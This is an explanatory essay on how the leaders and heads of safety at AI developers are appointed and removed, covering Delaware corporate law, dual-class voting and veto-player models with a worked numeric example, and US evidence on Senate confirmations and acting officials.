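# Veto points and appointment checks on the leadership of AI developers

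## Who chooses the leaders of an AI developer, and where can the choice be blocked?

A veto point is a stage at which a person or body can stop a decision by refusing consent. An appointment check is a rule that requires someone other than the person choosing a leader to approve the choice, or allows them to reverse it. Governments have long used such rules. The United States Senate, for example, votes on the president's choice of judges and cabinet members. Private companies can adopt them too, including developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

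The leaders who matter here are the chief executive and the heads of safety. Within limits set by the board of directors, the chief executive decides what the developer builds and when it goes on sale. The heads of safety lead the staff who assess the dangers of the developer's models and advise or decide on safeguards.

### The chain of appointment

In an ordinary US company, the shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive appoints the people below, including the heads of safety. The rules come mostly from the law of the state where the company is incorporated, usually Delaware for large companies.

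Under the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections that follow it, shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting. Each share carries one vote unless the company's founding document, called its certificate of incorporation or "charter", provides otherwise. The candidate with the most votes wins the seat, so an unopposed candidate needs only one vote unless the company sets a stricter rule. If the company fails to hold the election, any shareholder or director can, after a waiting period, ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to order one.

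Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the company or directs those who do. The next section lets the bylaws (the company's internal rules) or the board determine how officers take and hold their posts. It does not mention a chief executive or a head of safety. In practice, boards pick the chief executive and leave the lower posts to that person. The chief executive's power over safety posts is therefore delegated, and the board can take it back by changing the bylaws or passing a resolution.

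Dismissal follows the same chain as appointment. Holders of a majority of the votes can remove any director, with or without cause. Under the Code, they have no matching power over officers, so shareholders who want a new chief executive must normally persuade the directors or replace them. Some companies make directors slower to replace by using a staggered board, which divides them into as many as three groups whose terms end in different years. Shareholders there can remove a director only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. With three groups, a new majority shareholder may have to win two annual elections to replace most of the board.

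Any check also needs a rule for what happens if someone refuses consent. The post could stay empty, the old holder could stay on, or someone could fill it temporarily. Under the Delaware Code, directors and officers serve until a successor qualifies, unless they resign or are removed first, so by default the old holder stays. If an officer has already left, the board fills the vacancy unless the bylaws provide otherwise, and it may appoint an acting officer who hasn't passed the check.

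### Where a veto can enter

The election of directors is the easiest place to add a check, because the Code expressly provides for one there. A charter may give the holders of one class of shares the right to elect one or more directors, and only that class can then vote to remove those directors without cause. The shares need not be worth much. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were Anthropic's outside counsel on the design of its trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust elects directors through a class of shares with a very small financial claim. A body with this right elects some of the directors who choose the chief executive, and its directors can decide that choice on their own only if they have a majority of the board's votes.

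A charter can also require a second body's consent to a board's decision. Section 141 allows a charter to give some of the board's powers to other people, so a company could, for example, require a foundation's agreement before a new chief executive takes office. A vote that a nominee needs in order to take the post is a confirmation. A company can also issue a golden share, which has little economic value but carries a veto or an appointment right.

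A board can also reserve the choice of a particular officer for one of its committees. A committee may exercise nearly all of the board's powers to run the business, though it cannot amend the bylaws. A company could therefore require a committee's approval to appoint or remove its head of safety. This would leave the decision to very few people, since by default a committee of three directors can act on two votes. But the board creates its committees by resolution, and a later board majority can ordinarily dissolve a committee or change its members, unless the charter or bylaws prevent it.

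Finally, a regulator outside the company can hold a veto. In some industries, a private firm cannot appoint someone to a senior post if they fail the regulator's fit-and-proper test, which assesses whether they may hold it. The company cannot remove a test created by statute, whereas shareholders and directors with enough votes can amend a veto written into its charter or bylaws.

### Share classes and the arithmetic of control

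The strength of any internal check depends on who holds the votes. Delaware companies may issue different classes of shares, with full, limited or no voting powers, under the Delaware Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights*. A class's voting rights may differ from its claim on profits.

Suppose that a company has 100 shares. The founders own 10 of them, at ten votes each, and everyone else owns 90, at one vote each. The founders cast 100 of the 190 votes, about 53%, with 10% of the shares. If all the shares vote together, the founders can fill every seat on the board and not merely 53% of the seats, because each seat goes to the candidate with the most votes. (A charter may instead adopt cumulative voting, which lets a holder pile all its votes on a few candidates. On a board of five, the other shareholders' 90 votes would then be enough for two seats.)

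If the company in this example raises money by selling ten more one-vote shares, the founders will hold exactly half of the votes, and selling one more share will put them in the minority. Founders with *k* votes per share have a majority once they own more than 1/(*k* + 1) of all the shares. That threshold is 9.1% at ten votes per share, 4.8% at twenty and about 2% at fifty. The Congressional Research Service's *Dual Class Stock* (2021), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that ten to one is the most common ratio and that some firms use twenty to one. FINRA's *Supervoters and Stocks*, a guide for investors, mentions fifty to one.

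About three quarters of listed US companies gave all shares equal votes when the Congressional Research Service wrote. But *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) found that the proportion of newly listed companies with unequal votes rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025, with the recent growth concentrated in founder-led technology firms backed by venture capital. The largest case, SpaceX, listed in June 2026, after the paper's data end. The public got one-vote shares, while Elon Musk and a small group of insiders got ten-vote shares. Musk has a claim on about 42% of the company's cash flows and holds more than 80% of the votes.

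A listed company is a controlled company if one shareholder or group can elect most of its directors, and stock exchanges exempt such companies from some of their governance rules. If the controlling shareholder is also the chief executive, the chief executive elects the directors, who appoint the chief executive. A board committee or safety officer meant to restrain the chief executive then ultimately depends on that same person.

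People have long disagreed about whether unequal votes are bad. Defenders argue that investors are free to buy other shares, and that founders need time to pursue an unusual idea without pressure from the stock market or hostile bidders. Critics answer that a founder whom nobody can remove may waste the other shareholders' money. One compromise is a sunset provision, a charter term that gives all shares equal votes after a set number of years or an event such as the founder's death. The Congressional Research Service cites a count by institutional investors in which 26% of newly listed dual-class firms had a time-based sunset in 2017 and 51% in the first half of 2021.

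Adams and Ferreira found no sign that chief executives of firms with unequal votes stay in office longer than others, contrary to what the critics' argument would suggest. They also review theoretical models in which unequal votes make it easier for control to change hands, since a buyer needs fewer shares and the seller has less room to hold out for a high price. However, their data are descriptive, and an average over thousands of firms does not show who wanted each departure. Where one person holds most of the votes, a sale of control also needs that person's agreement. For appointment checks, the relevant case is a leader who refuses to go, and similar average tenure is weak evidence that anyone else could remove that leader.

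### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a type of for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. These duties are not a check on who is appointed to lead the company.

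The balancing duty is loose. A director meets it by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of that decision. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue to enforce the duty, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At an unlisted company worth $500 billion, the threshold would be about $10 billion in shares.

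Public benefit corporation (PBC) status affects what directors may consider when they choose a chief executive, and it could help a board defend passing over a candidate who would have brought in more profit. Shareholders still elect the directors. To give anyone else a say in who leads the company, a PBC has to add a share class, a consent right or some other device.

### Appointment, removal and the release veto

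A company can give different people the power to appoint a leader, the power to remove one, and the power to block what a leader does. People who discuss AI governance often don't distinguish between these powers.

Power over an appointment applies only when the post is being filled, and a body that approved a chief executive may have no control over that person afterwards. The power to dismiss someone lasts as long as the appointment does, and it can be used abruptly, as when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Removal protection, such as the for-cause rule on staggered boards, limits who may dismiss an office-holder or for what reasons.

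A release veto is the power to stop or delay a model's release. Its holder may have no influence over who runs the company. A trust or foundation might also elect the whole board without having the right to halt a particular model.

The power to veto decisions and the power to appoint and remove people affect each other. If a head of safety can block a release but the chief executive can dismiss them at will, a chief executive who wants the release can replace them with someone more willing. The veto is then only as strong as the head of safety's protection from removal. A head of safety with a secure post but no veto can object for years without being able to stop a release.

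A recent agreement would increase oversight without transferring any of these powers. On 29 September 2026, leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Each company would designate an independent board committee to oversee safety controls, receive auditors' reports and ensure that the company deals with the problems they identify, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord also calls for an internal team to check that the controls work. The four layers of control listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* give the committee no say over who leads that team and no express power to stop a release. The committee's role as reported is mainly to supervise, though a company could add either power.

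### What the checks are for

One aim of appointment checks, according to supporters, is to keep unsuitable people from controlling a technology that may become very powerful. Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's founders believed the laws and norms that constrain other powerful technologies did not yet constrain AI companies. If so, the character and judgment of the people in charge matter more than usual. But somebody has to judge who is unsuitable. Adams and Ferreira point out that an arrangement that protects visionary executives when they are right will also protect them when they are wrong. Appointment checks have the opposite problem, since a body that can block a reckless leader can also block a good one.

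The other aim is to protect safety staff from commercial pressure, because they sometimes have to recommend delaying the model releases that earn a developer money. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where independent oversight helps to stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Seven of the twelve developers also scored 0% on the involvement of internal auditors, and it was often unclear who made the final decision or had a veto. A zero means that a developer's published policy did not commit it to the role, though someone may still have been doing the work.

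Even a full score would not show who appoints the risk officer or who can dismiss them. The first aim calls for a check on the board's choice of chief executive, and the second for a check on the chief executive's choice of head of safety. A company may well have one check and lack the other. Outsiders who elect most of a board have no direct control over the dismissal of a head of safety unless the directors or the company's rules take that decision away from the chief executive.

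## When does a veto change who gets the job?

The right to refuse a nominee does not guarantee influence over who gets the job. The proposer usually has some idea of what the veto holder will accept, and the veto holder has to consider what will happen after a refusal. Economists and political scientists have modeled this situation mathematically, mostly to explain public budgets, legislation and appointments to the US Supreme Court. The models can also be applied to companies, because they depend mainly on who proposes, who must consent and what happens if consent is refused.

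### Proposals made against a fallback

The basic model comes from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), a study of local referendums. Officials, such as a school superintendent, propose a budget, and voters accept or reject it. Voters cannot amend the proposal or put forward their own. If they reject it, spending reverts to a fallback, such as zero or the previous year's budget, that is set by law and that the officials cannot change.

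Romer and Rosenthal assumed that everyone takes part in a single vote and that the officials know what each voter wants. Voters do not make deals with one another. Each has an ideal level of spending and likes a budget less the further it is from that level. The officials want to spend as much as possible.

Under these assumptions, the officials propose the largest budget that at least half of the voters like at least as much as the fallback, so a worse fallback gets them a larger budget. Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend $10 million and cares only about how far the budget is from that figure. This voter will accept up to $11 million if a rejection would leave $9 million, and up to $20 million if it would leave nothing.

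Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that must demolish an old bridge to build a new one. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on its replacement, even though standard cost-benefit analysis suggests the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the old one's condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters will approve a project so expensive that every one of them would have preferred a cheaper version. Most voters can be better off if officials may levy some tax without their approval, because rejecting a proposal then no longer leaves them with no service.

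A later rule change in Oregon tested the theory. School districts there could raise a certain amount without a vote, based on their 1916 spending and growing by 6% a year, and needed voters' approval for anything above it. If voters refused, the district had to fall back on that amount, which for many was zero or close to it. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" rule raised the fallback to at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that the new rule sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative. The study is about budgets, not jobs, and Romer and Rosenthal had devised the theory themselves. But voters had a veto both before and after 1987, and it gave them more influence once a refusal would cut school funding by less.

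### A worked example

A scale from 0 (most cautious) to 100 (fastest release) can describe how a head of safety would act in the job. For example, a chief executive might propose a candidate, wanting someone as close to 90 as possible, while the committee that must consent prefers 30. The committee accepts anyone at least as close to 30 as the fallback, meaning whoever would do the job if it refused.

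Suppose an incumbent at 50 stays on if the committee rejects the nominee. The incumbent is 20 points from the committee's position, so the committee accepts anyone from 10 to 50, and the chief executive nominates someone at 50. The new head is no more cautious than the old one, but without the veto the chief executive would have chosen someone at 90.

Now suppose that the committee has the same members, views and formal power, but the incumbent has already left and a refusal leaves an acting head at 90 in charge. This fallback is 60 points from the committee's position, so the committee will accept anyone up to 90. The chief executive nominates someone at 90, and the veto has no effect.

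If the incumbent is at 20 and the committee accepts anyone from 20 to 40, the chief executive can nominate someone at 40. A second veto holder at 25, such as a trust or a regulator, would accept only people from 20 to 30, so the chief executive would have to nominate someone at 30 instead.

| If consent is refused | Who can pass | Nominee |
|---|---|---|
| An incumbent at 50 stays | 10 to 50 | 50 |
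| An acting head at 90 takes over | 0 to 90 | 90 |
| An incumbent at 20 stays | 20 to 40 | 40 |
| An incumbent at 20 stays, and a second veto holder is at 25 | 20 to 30 | 30 |

If the proposer's position *p* is above both the single veto holder's position *v* and the fallback *q*, the nominee is at *v* + |*v* − *q*|, or at *p* if *p* is lower. A committee with a veto and a position of 30 therefore gets exactly what it wants if the fallback is also at 30. For each point the fallback is above or below 30, the nominee is one point further above 30, up to the position of the chief executive, who is the proposer.

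An extremely cautious fallback can therefore weaken a cautious committee. Suppose the company is not allowed to release any model while the post is empty, which puts the fallback at 0. The committee doesn't want to stop all releases, so it accepts anyone up to 60. That is worse for the committee than keeping an incumbent at 50. An empty post could instead put the fallback at 90, if the chief executive makes the safety decisions until someone fills it.

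A chief executive can often choose the fallback, unlike the officials in Romer and Rosenthal's model. An executive who may pick the acting head can put someone at 90 in the job and never send the committee a nominee, much as US presidents have sometimes relied on acting officials. To prevent this, a company could let the committee choose the acting head or limit how long an acting appointment lasts.

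### What the power to dismiss does to the result

Suppose next that the chief executive can dismiss the head of safety at any time and install someone at 90. Dismissal has drawbacks, perhaps bad publicity or resignations, which the chief executive dislikes as much as having a head of safety who is 15 points too cautious. A head who acts below 75 is more than 15 points too cautious for the chief executive, so the head can keep the job only by acting at 75 or above, whoever confirmed them.

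The committee may have won a nominee at 40 or even 30, but that person now has to act like someone at 75. Even a head of safety who doesn't care about keeping the job has a reason to give way, because a successor would act at 90. A head confirmed at 40 could act at 40 only if the chief executive would lose at least 50 points by dismissing them.

The company could instead require the committee's consent to a replacement. If the current head, at 40, stays whenever the committee refuses, the committee would accept only someone from 20 to 40 and would refuse a replacement at 90. This works only if the old head remains in office until the committee has approved a successor. If the chief executive can dismiss first and appoint an acting head at 90, a refusal once again leaves someone at 90 in the job, and the committee loses its influence over the successor as well.

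### More than one veto holder

In the worked example, a second veto holder made the result more cautious, but this doesn't always happen. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) presents a general theory of decisions that require several people or bodies to agree. Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change a policy, with bodies deciding by majority vote. Each player has an ideal policy and prefers options closer to it. He measures how open a system is to change by the set of options that could defeat the status quo, which he calls its winset. He notes that "default solution" would be more accurate than "status quo", since refusing a change doesn't always leave things as they were.

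Adding a veto player never makes this set larger, because everyone who had to agree before must still agree, but it may not make the set smaller. With an incumbent at 20, a second veto holder at 35 would accept anyone from 20 to 50. The committee at 30 already rules out everyone above 40, so the second body adds a step without changing who can be appointed. A company could add several such bodies without further limiting the chief executive's choices.

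Moving veto players further apart along the same line can only shrink the set of changes they would all accept or leave it the same. A chief executive who controls nominations is a veto player too, since nobody gets the job without being nominated. If the incumbent is at 50, the chief executive at 90 and the committee at 30, the chief executive will not nominate anyone below 50 and the committee will not accept anyone above 50, so the new head must also be at 50.

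Tsebelis's third result is that a divided body is easier to win over than a united one. This holds only when the body decides at least two issues, because on a single scale a body with an odd number of members follows its middle member. In his example, three legislators set a defence budget and a social security budget, and any two of them form a majority. Unless the three legislators' ideal budgets lie on a straight line when plotted, two of them can agree on a change whatever the current budgets are.

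If the fallback is at a distance *d* from the centre of a body's views, a majority will accept nothing further from the centre than *d* + 2*r*, where *r* measures how divided the members are and is zero for a single person. If *d* is 20 and *r* is 3, a majority might accept a candidate up to 26 points away, while a single person at the centre would accept one only up to 20 points away. Tsebelis adds that *r* is usually small. Still, a chief executive who faces a divided committee has more ways to build a majority for a favoured candidate.

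Tsebelis's theory describes the range of possible changes but doesn't predict which one will happen. Romer and Rosenthal's model predicts the outcome by giving one side the sole right to propose. This is why every nominee in the worked example is at the end of the acceptable range closest to the chief executive.

### Appointing one member of a group

The head of safety in the example acts alone, but many appointees join a board or committee where they have one vote. Suppose a safety committee has five members, at 10, 25, 40, 60 and 80, and decides by majority. The member at 40 is decisive. If the member at 10 leaves and someone at 90 joins, the middle position rises to 60, and no newcomer could push it higher. If the member at 80 leaves instead and someone at 90 joins, the middle position stays at 40. A veto over a new member matters most when filling the vacancy could shift the middle position.

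Models of Supreme Court appointments use this idea. In *Are Supreme Court Nominations a Move-the-Median Game?*, Cameron and Kastellec (2016) show that several earlier models, including an influential one by Moraski and Shipan (1999), are versions of a single framework. In it, the president nominates a justice, the Senate accepts or refuses, and the Court's decisions follow the views of its middle justice. Everyone knows everyone else's views, and there is only one round. In Moraski and Shipan's version, senators care only about the views of the resulting middle justice, while the president also cares about the nominee's views.

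When a justice on the conservative side leaves, a president who is more conservative than the Court's middle justice can nominate someone who shares his views, because a conservative successor will not move the middle. When a justice on the liberal side leaves, a conservative successor would shift the Court, so the president's choice depends on the Senate. If the Senate's middle member is more liberal than the middle justice, the Senate will refuse any such shift, and the president can do no better than nominate someone with the middle justice's views. A Senate slightly more conservative than the middle justice allows a limited shift, and a much more conservative one leaves the president free again. Moraski and Shipan found support for these predictions in the kinds of nominees presidents chose.

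Krehbiel's version (2007) assumes instead that senators judge the nominee's own views, regardless of the effect on the Court, so it works like Romer and Rosenthal's model and the worked example. The researchers also disagree about the fallback. Moraski and Shipan use the middle of the eight remaining justices. Cameron and Kastellec follow Krehbiel in using the middle justice from before the vacancy, because a Court of eight cannot easily overturn existing decisions.

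Snyder and Weingast (2000), in *The American System of Shared Powers*, modelled appointments to the National Labor Relations Board, a US agency with several members, as a bargain between the president and the Senate in which neither side makes the other a final offer. The two sides first agree on a target policy for the board, then appoint members to move the board to it. An appointee might be more extreme than the agreed policy, because one new member has to pull the whole board towards it. An observer who looked only at that appointee could misjudge who had won the bargain.

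### Why few rejections don't show that a veto is idle

The committee approves the nominee in every case in the worked example, although the nominees range from 30 to 90. A chief executive who knows what the committee will accept has no reason to propose anyone it will refuse, particularly if a rejection would be embarrassing. The committee can therefore approve every nominee whether its veto is powerful or useless.

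To measure a veto's effect, researchers must estimate whom the proposer would have chosen without it. They must therefore place the proposer, the veto holder, the nominee and the fallback on one scale. Cameron and Kastellec did this for 46 Supreme Court nominations between 1937 and 2010, of which the Senate confirmed 39. They estimated the nominees' views from newspaper editorials written at the time, so that the nominees' later decisions as justices would not affect the scores. Earlier researchers had built a common scale using only the presidents who, as Moraski and Shipan's results suggested, were free to choose. Doing the same would have assumed part of the theory being tested, so Cameron and Kastellec used all the presidents.

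The tests provided very little support for the theory. The most successful version correctly predicted about 68% of individual senators' votes and about 60% of the Senate's decisions. Most of its errors overestimated opposition. Senators it predicted would vote against a nominee were about three times as likely to vote in favour as against. In roughly a third of nominations, the Senate confirmed someone whom every version of the theory predicted it would reject. Over 70% of the nominees were further from the Senate's middle member than the old middle justice was.

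The Senate's veto may still have ruled out some people whom presidents would have liked to nominate, but presidents had much more freedom than the theory predicts. The model leaves out that senators may value a nominee's qualifications or popularity, or may dislike the conflict of refusing one. If a committee at an AI developer is similarly reluctant to refuse, its veto will have less effect than the worked example suggests.

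Companies make few such appointments and rarely publish the names they considered, so a study like Cameron and Kastellec's would be hard to repeat for AI developers. A change in the fallback, as in Oregon, would provide more informative evidence, as would records of candidates whom a chief executive dropped before asking for consent.

### Deadlock

Veto holders can also block changes that a company needs. Tsebelis takes no general position on whether change should be difficult. He argues that people who like the current situation will want many veto players, while people who dislike it will want few. The ability to act matters most when the result of blocking a change is harmful.

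Suppose that, on a scale of how cautious people are, the incumbent is at 20 and the two bodies that must approve a successor are at 30 and 15. The first accepts people from 20 to 40 and the second from 10 to 20. Both would like a change, because one finds the incumbent too cautious and the other not cautious enough. But the only successor both would accept is also at 20.

Deadlock can also keep a reckless leader in place. If the head of safety and the chief executive are both at 90 and the committee is at 30, the committee would prefer almost any replacement. But if the chief executive must also consent, nobody below 90 can be appointed. A rule requiring joint consent for removal would stop the committee from dismissing a reckless head of safety, just as it would stop the chief executive from dismissing a cautious one.

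If the board, a foundation and the main investors must all agree to dismiss a chief executive, any one of them can keep the chief executive in the job. If each can dismiss the chief executive alone, that person has to keep all of them satisfied and may become reluctant to make any controversial decision, including delaying a release. A company can avoid some of this by using different rules for appointment and removal. For example, it could require two bodies to approve a new chief executive but let one of them dismiss that person. The body that can dismiss would still have to consider who takes over.

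A veto that causes deadlock may not last. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) studied institutions with vetoes, such as upper houses of parliament, in parliamentary and semi-presidential democracies. They found that governments were more likely to weaken or abolish institutions with strong vetoes, unless the institution's membership consistently matched the government's. If companies behave similarly, the vetoes that last may tend to be held by people who already agree with the chief executive.

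### Where the model stops working

The one-dimensional model leaves out a candidate's competence and honesty. A committee at 30 on the scale might reasonably prefer a brilliant investigator at 60 to a mediocre incumbent at 50, and a chief executive could use that preference to get a less cautious person approved. Two sides that disagree about the speed of releases may also agree to replace someone who is bad at the job, even where the model predicts deadlock.

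The model also assumes that everyone knows how a nominee will behave, but presidents have sometimes been wrong about this. On one of Cameron and Kastellec's two scales, eight nominees were on the opposite side of the middle justice from the president who chose them. The best known are Earl Warren and William Brennan, both nominated by President Eisenhower. Cameron and Kastellec also describe a model by Bailey and Spitzer (2015) in which uncertainty about a nominee's future views gives the president a reason to choose someone very extreme, to reduce the risk of moving the Court in the wrong direction. A chief executive who is unsure how independent a new head of safety will become might do the same.

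Real veto holders can often refuse more than once. In a two-round model by Jo, Primo and Sekiya, which Cameron and Kastellec also discuss, the president may have to compromise more than in a single round, because after a rejection the president's successor might come from the other party and fill the seat. A committee that expects the chief executive to leave soon could also hold out, if the fallback is tolerable in the meantime. In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, Romer and Rosenthal (1979) extended their own model to uncertain turnout and to a series of elections, where officials can try again after a defeat.

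Finally, the worked example treats each post separately, and Romer and Rosenthal assumed that voters make no deals with each other. In a company, though, the same few people negotiate over many posts and decisions. A chief executive might accept a head of safety at 30 in return for the committee's support for a new head of product, or for a smaller safety budget. Someone who looked only at the safety appointment would conclude that the committee had got everything it wanted.

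## What have confirmation votes and protection from dismissal done in public institutions?

Under the US Constitution, the president nominates the principal officers of the executive branch, such as cabinet secretaries and agency heads, and the Senate must confirm them. More than 1,300 posts now need a Senate vote, as Piper and Lewis report in *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* (2022). Congress has also limited the president's power to dismiss some officials, although the Supreme Court overturned many of those limits in June 2026.

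### The backlog of appointments

Most appointees leave with the president who chose them, so each new administration has to fill hundreds of posts at once. By the autumn of President Biden's first year, the Senate had confirmed people for only 127 of the 800 most important policymaking posts. After 16 months, Biden had filled 350 of 799, according to *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance* (Richardson, Piper and Lewis, 2025). His pace was not unusual, as about a quarter of key Senate-confirmed posts were vacant on average between 1977 and 2005. Piper and Lewis say the problem has since grown. Researchers count a post as vacant whenever it has no confirmed holder, even if an acting official is doing the work.

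The Partnership for Public Service (2021), a nonprofit that tracks appointments, blames slower confirmations and more vacancies on the number of posts that need Senate confirmation and the complexity of the process. It argues that the backlog weakens the Senate as well as the president, because it makes it harder for the Senate to hold officials accountable.

But the Senate can vote only on people whom the president nominates. Between 1996 and 2016, nearly 40% of the vacancies reported to Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, never led to a nomination, according to a draft of *Control without Confirmation* (Kinane 2019).

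### How an acting official takes over

In 1868, Congress gave presidents the power to fill vacancies temporarily. Acting officials could serve for 30 days until 1988, when Congress raised the limit to 120 days. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 raised it again, to 210 days, and set out who may serve.

When the head of an agency resigns, the deputy, whom the Act calls the first assistant, becomes acting head by default. The president can instead choose someone the Senate has confirmed for another post, or a senior employee who has worked at the agency for at least 90 days.

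The 210 days then begin. If the president nominates a permanent head, the acting head may stay while the nomination is before the Senate. If the Senate rejects or returns the nomination, or the president withdraws it, another 210 days begin, and the same happens if a second nomination fails. New presidents get an extra 90 days when they take office.

An acting head who starts on a new president's first day could therefore serve for 300 days, then 210, then another 210. That is 720 days, about half of a four-year term, not counting the time the Senate spends on the two nominations. If the Senate dislikes a nominee and doesn't vote, the acting head stays in office longer.

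Even these limits are weak. Piper and Lewis note that the Act has no provisions to enforce them and that some acting officials have stayed too long. The Government Accountability Office may send a letter reporting the violation, and someone affected by an official's decision may challenge that decision in court. An agency can also delegate most of a vacant post's functions to another official with no time limit. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had the same leader throughout President Trump's first term, though the Senate confirmed no one to the post. The Drug Enforcement Administration, which has more than 7,000 employees, had no confirmed head from 2015 until President Biden's nominee took over in 2021.

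The Vacancies Act therefore often lets a president choose who runs an agency while it has no confirmed leader. If the Senate would refuse the president's preferred candidate, the president may be able to have someone similar run the agency for two years.

Richardson and colleagues point out that boards and commissions have no acting members, although some laws let members stay after their terms expire until someone replaces them. A president therefore can't use a temporary appointment to add an ally to a commission. An empty seat may still suit a president who wants the commission to do less, particularly if it needs a minimum number of members to make decisions.

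### Whether presidents leave posts unfilled on purpose

Kinane argues that many vacancies are deliberate. In her model, the president first appoints an acting official or leaves the post empty, then decides whether to nominate someone for the Senate to confirm. If the Senate refuses, the acting official stays or the post remains empty. Seeking confirmation takes time and political effort, so a president who is content with the initial arrangement may not nominate anyone.

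The president's preference depends on the post and on plans for the agency. A president who wants an agency to do more needs someone in charge, and an acting official can start at once, but one who wants it to do less may prefer to leave the post empty, because an agency without a leader tends to start fewer initiatives. The model predicts that presidents will leave influential posts empty in agencies they want to shrink, even when the Senate agrees with them.

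To test these predictions, Kinane used government directories to record who held each Senate-confirmed post in 15 departments every year from 1977 to 2015. Confirmed officials held the post in 80.4% of the 10,331 observations, acting officials in 10.4%, and nobody in 9.2%. She treated a president as wanting to expand an agency if the president's budget request exceeded the agency's average funding over the previous two years by more than inflation, and as wanting to shrink it if the request was below that average. She also used job descriptions to separate posts with real influence over policy from mainly administrative ones.

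The results in the 2019 draft are in the predicted direction, but the differences are small. After adjusting for other factors, Kinane estimated that an influential post had an 8.3% chance of having an acting official if the president wanted to expand the agency and 7.3% if the president wanted to shrink it. If there were no real difference, a gap at least that large would appear about 8% of the time. The chance of an empty post was 6.3% for agencies the president wanted to expand and 7.3% for those the president wanted to shrink, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

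The estimated chance that a post had a confirmed holder was 65% in an administration's first year and 85% afterwards, but it was about the same whether or not the president's party controlled the Senate. If presidents mainly used vacancies to get around a hostile Senate, one would expect more vacancies when the other party controlled it. The number of posts to fill probably explains many more vacancies than strategy does.

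Kinane's published article of 2021, which extends the data to 2016, also concludes that presidents are more likely to use acting officials in posts that can help them expand what an agency does. According to Ramanathan's summary for the American Political Science Association, the article also finds that after the 1998 Act let acting officials stay longer, presidents became more likely to appoint them even in agencies they wanted to shrink. This before-and-after comparison is better evidence that the rule matters than a comparison between agencies, because it compares the same kinds of posts. But other parts of American politics also changed after 1998, including relations between the parties, so the new rule may not account for the whole increase.

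### What happens to agencies without a confirmed leader

Acting officials often know their agencies well, but they expect to leave soon. Richardson and colleagues give the example of Kathleen McGettigan, a career official who ran the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, for the first months of Biden's presidency. The agency had a long-standing backlog of retirement claims, which its staff processed by hand. Automating the work would have taken years and required help from hundreds of other agencies. Neither an acting head nor her staff had much reason to work hard on a plan that her successor might drop.

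Piper and Lewis tested whether agencies with long vacancies perform worse. In 2020, they and their colleagues surveyed senior federal officials, and 1,485 of the 16,232 they invited responded. Respondents rated their own agency's performance from 1 to 5. Piper and Lewis averaged the ratings for each agency with at least five respondents and compared them with how many months the agency had lacked a confirmed head since January 2017. The main analysis covered 76 agencies, whose top posts had been vacant for an average of 17 months out of 42.

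Each year of vacancy was associated with a rating 0.07 to 0.13 points lower. An agency with no confirmed head during the 42 months scored about 0.25 to 0.46 points lower than one with a confirmed head throughout. The upper estimate is substantial, since the agencies' average ratings ranged from 2.8 to 4.9. Frequent changes of leader had no clear effect once the researchers accounted for how long the post was vacant. Officials in agencies with long vacancies also reported less investment in the future, lower job satisfaction and less support from congressional committees.

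The survey measured agencies only once, so it cannot show whether an agency's performance fell after its head left. Poor performance may also prolong vacancies, since presidents may fill posts in struggling agencies last, or good candidates may turn those jobs down. Piper and Lewis checked for this and found that agencies whose staff were rated less skilled in 2014 tended to have longer vacancies later, but the link was too weak to rule out chance. They also calculated that an unmeasured cause would have to explain about 26% of the remaining variation in both vacancies and performance to eliminate the link between the two, but only a little over 5% to make it statistically insignificant.

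Another problem is that people may rate their own agencies too generously. Richardson and colleagues used other questions from the same survey, in which officials rated agencies other than their own, mostly ones they worked with closely. Across 125 agencies, longer vacancies again went with lower ratings. A post vacant for the whole 42 months went with a rating about two thirds of a standard deviation lower. Republicans and Democrats generally agreed about which agencies performed well, so the result is unlikely to be due only to officials' views of the president.

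In this second study, most of the damage came early in a vacancy, and further months made little difference. There were hints that performance might recover if a vacancy lasted long enough. The researchers suggest that people may come to treat a long-serving acting head as permanent, which would let the acting head take on longer projects and make others more willing to help. That would improve the agency's work but weaken the Senate's check, because an acting official would gain the practical advantages of a confirmed leader without being confirmed.

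Neither study isolates the effect of Senate approval, because a confirmed head differs from an acting one both in having the Senate's backing and in expecting to stay. Piper and Lewis argue that approval by both branches gives a leader clearer authority over staff and more credibility with outsiders, but a permanent head chosen by the president alone might get most of the same benefits. For an AI developer, these studies are better evidence against long acting appointments than for a confirmation vote.

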